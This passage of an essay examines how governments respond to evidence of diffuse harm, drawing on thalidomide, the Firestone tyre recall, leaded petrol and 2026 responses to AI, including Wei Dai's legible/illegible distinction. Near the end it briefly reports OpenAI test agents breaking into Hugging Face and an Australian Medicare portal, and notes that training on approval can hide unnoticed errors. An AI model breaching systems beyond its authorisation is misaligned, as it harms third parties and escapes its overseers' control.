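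A bill to tighten drug regulation was already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, initially over high prices. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed the bill, and the White House did not support it early on.

News of the birth defects did not save the bill at first. In the spring of 1962 Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who had seen affected children in Europe, described the defects to the FDA and then to Congress. The New York Times and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, and interest faded. In July, Kefauver's staff took the story to the Washington Post, which put Kelsey on its front page as the heroine who had kept a bad drug off the market. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* recounts that most Americans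 still knew nothing about the danger, although Germany and Britain had withdrawn the drug eight months earlier. Both houses passed the bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the national shock, rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation, for the bill's passage. The order of events suggests that both were needed. Taussig had reported the same facts in the spring, but the press took them up only after a senator with a struggling bill had a reason to publicise them. The Post's version also centred on an identifiable person, although she was a heroine rather than a victim.

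The law's most important new requirement was proof that a drug works. This answered a complaint from Kefauver's hearings, where a former drug company executive had testified that some products were useless. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe, and an earlier law already covered safety. The shock over thalidomide therefore led Congress to pass a measure that Kefauver had largely designed for other problems, although it did tighten control of trials, which thalidomide had shown to be lax. The earlier law also passed after a drug disaster. According to the FDA's historian, bills to reform drug regulation were floundering in 1937 when a company sold a medicine dissolved in a chemical relative of antifreeze. People died, and Congress passed the reform the following year.

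Laws that pass in this way can have serious drawbacks. Approvals of new drugs fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the 1962 law to 15.7 a year in the decade after it. Some of the missing drugs presumably did not work, but critics argued that the law also held back good ones and raised prices.

### The analyst who noticed the tyres

In June 1998 a member of the claims staff at State Farm, the largest US car insurer, called the company about a Firestone ATX tyre. The tread had peeled off along with one of the steel belts underneath, which can make a driver lose control. Three similar calls came in July. Samuel Boyden, a researcher at the company, searched its older files and ended up with 21 such cases, including two deaths. Fourteen involved the Ford Explorer, a popular sport utility vehicle.

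Boyden emailed the list to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and got no reply. He told a hearing of the House Committee on Commerce (2001) that he phoned NHTSA in 1999 with ten more cases and reported about 35 more when his contact there called him that December, bringing the total to 66. He had seen no such pattern with any other tyre.

An official at NHTSA read the email and decided it needed no further review. The agency's head, Sue Bailey, defended that decision at the hearing. Firestone had made about 47 million of these tyres by the end of 1999, NHTSA had received 46 reports about them over nine years, and every kind of tyre sometimes fails.

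The low rate of one report per million tyres reflects how often people contact NHTSA. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, testified that most drivers simply replace a failed tyre. He said NHTSA often opened investigations after as few as two complaints, so 21 from a single insurer was almost "astronomical". Firestone had meanwhile received about 1,800 claims for damage or injury, the first 16 of them in 1992, but had not shared them with NHTSA, which had not asked for them.

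Firestone's own records showed that one factory, in Decatur, Illinois, made 17% to 18% of the tyres in question but accounted for 57% of the tread separations in 1999. If those shares are comparable, a Decatur tyre was about six times as likely to fail as one from the other factories, a ratio that can be calculated without knowing how many tyres were on the road.

On February 7, 2000, the Houston television station KHOU broadcast an investigation that featured two deaths. Viewers began to contact NHTSA, followed by other journalists and by lawyers who were suing the companies.

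| Date | What happened | Complaints at NHTSA | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1999 | NHTSA sees no reason to investigate | 46 | Not given |
| May 2, 2000 | NHTSA opens an investigation | 90 | 4 |
| August 1 | Three days before NHTSA suggests a recall | 193 | 21 |
| August 9 | Firestone announces a recall of 14.4 million tyres | Over 300 | 46 |
| August 31 | A week before the hearing | 1,400 | 88 |

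Complaints rose thirtyfold in eight months. The tyres cannot have deteriorated that fast, so most of the increase must have come from publicity. In drug monitoring, analysts try to remove the effect of a surge like this, but here it revealed years of harm, because people were reporting old accidents.

NHTSA had the legal power to act sooner. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could find a defect from a product's performance record alone, without identifying an engineering fault. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) explains that failures need not be a large share of the total and that the failure rates of comparable products are relevant. The agency could have started comparing Firestone's tyres with other makes in July 1998. When it eventually did, it found that Firestone's had a far worse record.

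### A law that required better data

Congress passed the TREAD Act in October 2000, less than three months after the Firestone tyre recall. The Act required NHTSA to make manufacturers submit early-warning data, including claims of death and injury, and report similar problems abroad. Ford had no duty to tell NHTSA when it replaced Firestone tyres in Gulf states in 1999. NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put the early-warning rules into effect.

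Congress had thus responded to a television broadcast by demanding better statistics. Oddly, the new law did not require any data from insurers, although an insurer had spotted the problem, as the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002) noted.

Thirteen years later the same office published *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), which found that manufacturers were sorting failures into 24 broad categories, though a car may have over 15,000 components. Each manufacturer used the categories differently, and some wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead of "fire". NHTSA's investigators considered the quarterly totals of little use. NHTSA had never worked out what its statistical tests would show if there were no defects, so it could not tell a real trend from random variation. It set aside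 about 90% of the roughly 330 consumer complaints it received each day.

General Motors fitted some cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position and disable the airbags. NHTSA had data on the fault from 2003. In November 2007 its staff considered investigating the airbag failures, decided against it and did not record why. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted more than 110 death claims. The 2000 law had given the regulator records that Boyden did not have, but it still lacked a baseline and enough trained people to examine them.

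### Fifty years of leaded petrol

Journalists could photograph the victims of both those harms. The damage from leaded petrol was much more diffuse. It could slightly lower a child's intelligence, but no doctor could say that petrol was the cause.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1922 | Companies begin adding lead to petrol |
| 1920s | Lead poisoning kills five workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, and sales resume after a short pause |
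| 1970 | The Clean Air Act and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) give the federal government clear authority |
| February 1972 | The EPA proposes a limit on health grounds |
| December 1973 | The EPA issues the rule, after a court orders it to decide within 30 days |
| By early 1975 | A panel of judges strikes the rule down |
| March 1976 | The full court restores it |
| 1987 | The lead content of leaded petrol falls below 0.1 grams per gallon, from about 2.2 before 1970 |

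The Bayway deaths were sudden, visible and clearly due to lead. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that 80% of the affected workers had convulsions. The deaths had less effect than the theory of focusing events predicts, because the industry blamed the workers' own carelessness and no federal agency then had a clear duty to protect the public from pollution. The deaths also showed only that concentrated lead could kill workers. It took statistics to study whether traces of lead in exhaust fumes harmed everyone else, and the industry paid for most of that research.

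Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson, two young EPA employees, drafted the first federal health-based rule to remove lead. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes the opposition they met. Companies that made lead additives could stop scientists they funded from publishing their results. One of these companies made Bridbord testify under oath for two days, and a lobbyist for one of them offered Hanson a better-paid job. Industry representatives told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential nutrient and warned that up to 50 refineries might not survive. One small, old refinery closed, purportedly because of the rules.

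The two men are not neutral witnesses, and some criticism of their evidence was fair. Children also swallowed lead from old paint, and the early studies did not separate the two sources. The director of the White House science office wrote that nobody could establish a correlation between lead in the air and lead in blood, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975). The EPA partly gave way, dropping its plan to tie the rule to a specific level of lead in the air and arguing instead that exhaust lead settled in roadside dust that children swallowed.

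A separate EPA rule required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install to meet limits on other pollutants. This rule met less resistance in court. The same appeals court upheld it in 1974, as the court later noted in *Lead Industries Ass'n v. EPA* (1980). Drivers could therefore buy unleaded petrol while the judges were still arguing about whether lead harmed children.

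In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the full D.C. Circuit restored the EPA's health rule on lead in petrol by five votes to four. The court accepted that a regulator has to rely more on policy judgement where science cannot yet settle a question. It also let the EPA consider petrol together with other sources of lead, so the agency did not have to prove that petrol alone was dangerous. That principle would help with any harm that has several causes, such as payroll errors that come partly from AI and partly from supervisors.

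Some of the best statistical evidence on leaded petrol appeared only after the rules limiting it took effect. Annest, Pirkle and colleagues found in 1983 that between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead in American petrol fell by 50% and the average level in people's blood fell by 37%, according to the Cry Wolf Project's summary of their study. The cuts let researchers observe a change across the whole population, whereas earlier they had compared people who differed in many ways. The EPA might never have obtained evidence of that quality if it had waited for it before acting.

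### Responses to AI in 2026

Aggregate evidence about AI led to new rules in 2026, but mostly from institutions that were dealing with the consequences themselves. From October 1, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), said that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363, and that moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education.

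STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions for its 2027 edition. It also made submissions public under the authors' names and required a video in which an author explains the work. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says the conference adopted these rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the number at recent editions.

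Wilson's scheme fits these cases well. Moderators and reviewers carry a heavy burden, while a limit affects each of thousands of authors only slightly. ArXiv and STOC also set their own submission rules, so they did not have to persuade anyone else. Nobody disputed the number of submissions, and neither rule relied on an estimate of how many papers were wrong, which would have been much easier to contest. By contrast, the Lancet audit of invented references measured errors, and publishers had done almost nothing about the papers it identified.

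Governments reacted more visibly to incidents than to statistical findings. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that weak safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state sued even though it had earlier said that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law.

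In June another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The strong reaction did not depend on the amount of harm. The incident had a named company, a named victim and an embarrassing delay.

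A bold claim about a trend can also spread quickly. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post declaring that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran an article whose headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". Abraham and colleagues, one of whom works for the organisation behind the database, describe the episode as a sign of public demand for such verdicts and of the responsibility to get them right. They say current incident reports cannot show exactly how likely such a harm is, so a short headline can easily overstate the evidence.

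### What so few cases can show

These examples cannot show whether governments need a dramatic event to act. Thalidomide and Firestone are famous because laws followed, and historians write less about the many findings that agencies handled quietly. At the time of the Firestone hearing, NHTSA typically opened 80 to 100 defect investigations a year, and more than half ended in recalls. Manufacturers carried out about 200 more recalls a year without NHTSA's influence. Most of these recalls cannot have needed a television exposé.

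Nor does every new AI policy follow a scandal. The UK's plan to monitor medical AI continuously, for example, came from an expert commission.

Judging by these cases, officials can act on a pattern in the records if they already have authority, a routine and staff. When they lack the authority, or the routine fails, the law seems to change only after a specific event. No regulator yet has such a routine for small declines in the quality of AI outputs, so the first serious finding will probably not lead to action until such an event occurs.

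### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, draws a distinction that bears on how leaders respond to such findings. Wei Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to release an AI system, or let others release one, until it is solved. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may go ahead without solving it.

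Dai argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so the release happens sooner and leaves less time for the illegible problems. Work on legible problems could therefore do more harm than good. By the same reasoning, making an illegible problem legible is almost as valuable as solving it. Dai is writing about threats to humanity's survival, but the distinction also applies to diffuse harm, which is hard for leaders to see until somebody counts it.

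Surveillance can show a minister a symptom that is easy to understand, such as a 20% rise in corrected payslips, but the minister may not understand the problem behind it. If the developer repairs the holiday-pay formula, corrections will return to normal. However, the formula may have been wrong because firms had stopped testing AI-written code, and that habit will produce other errors where nobody is counting them.

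Regulators can sometimes act on symptoms alone. The 1975 ruling allowed NHTSA to find a defect without knowing its cause, and replacing the tyres made drivers safer whether or not anyone understood why the old ones failed. But a response based on symptoms tends to miss products whose failures have not yet shown up. Firestone's first recall covered one tyre model from every factory, but covered its successor, the Wilderness AT, only if it was made in Decatur. Successor tyres from other factories had fewer recorded failures. NHTSA later found that this was partly because they were newer, since the treads rarely separated before three years of use. At the same age, tyres from two of those factories were failing in a similar way to the recalled model. Firestone's claims records already included 17 deaths linked to the tyres left out of the recall.

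A clean record can therefore be falsely reassuring, and Dai's argument suggests how this could cause harm. If a company's charts show no rise in errors, its leaders may use the model for harder work or reduce human checking. Both changes would be reasonable if the charts covered the errors that matter. In their scheme for classifying AI risks, Abraham and colleagues try to prevent this mistake by calling the first phase "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warning that it reflects the limits of detection and reporting.

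One commenter on Dai's post worries less about unfounded confidence than about the repairs, which the commenter thinks often make illegible problems worse. The commenter gives the example of training on human approval, which removes the mistakes people notice. Training a model to avoid recorded errors could similarly leave it with a larger share of errors that the records don't capture.

Another commenter raises a more basic objection, doubting the "halt assumption" that leaders will stop once problems are legible. About a week after Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. The historical cases partly support this doubt. Ford thought the tyre problem serious enough to replace tyres in the Gulf in 1999, but did not do so in the United States until the following year.

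If the objection is right, it weakens Dai's case against work on legible problems, because solving them would not bring forward releases that were going to happen anyway. It would also be a reason to expect less from surveillance, since a company that understands a finding may still prefer to keep selling. The finding therefore also has to be legible to someone outside the company who gains nothing from the sale. In the comments, Dai suggests that the most important illegible problem may be that leaders do not realise they should look beyond the problems they understand. A count of errors cannot correct that, but it might help to list what the count leaves out.

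### Features that give a finding weight

Four features seem to matter most: a named product, a baseline that nobody seriously disputes, visible victims, and someone an authority can order to act.

| Finding | Product | Baseline | Victims | Who could act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1961 | One drug | Close to zero | Children with a rare injury | Drug makers and regulators | A US law within 11 months |
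| Firestone tyres, 1998 | One family of tyres | Not yet calculated | Crash victims, scattered | One manufacturer | A recall after 25 months |
| Leaded petrol, 1920s | An additive from a few companies | Disputed for decades | Mostly impossible to identify | No federal agency before 1970 | A health rule after about 50 years |
| Invented references, 2026 | No model identified | Known from earlier papers | Mostly impossible to identify | Many separate publishers | Little action so far |

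Having someone who can be ordered to act comes closest to being essential for political action. The Bayway deaths had a named product and visible victims, but they led to little because no agency was responsible for responding. Visible victims seem to matter most for passing a new law. A solid baseline matters most when a company fights back, as the lead industry did for as long as it could blame paint. The authority also needs the product's name to know whom to address, and the lack of one is partly why the invented references have led to so little.

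A team that monitors AI can supply some of these features. It can record the exact model version, which ties the finding to a specific product. It can compare firms that received an update with similar firms that had not, and publish its method before the results arrive, which makes the baseline harder to dispute. It can also look for people who were affected. If corrected payslips rise from 1,000 to 1,200, the team cannot tell which 200 are extra, but a check of the code might identify 30 employees who lost a day's holiday pay because of the same faulty formula. With their permission, a journalist or legislator could hear from them.

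The team cannot create an authority with power over the developer. A labour inspector may be able to make one employer repay the missing wages, but the model would still write the same formula for every other firm that uses it.
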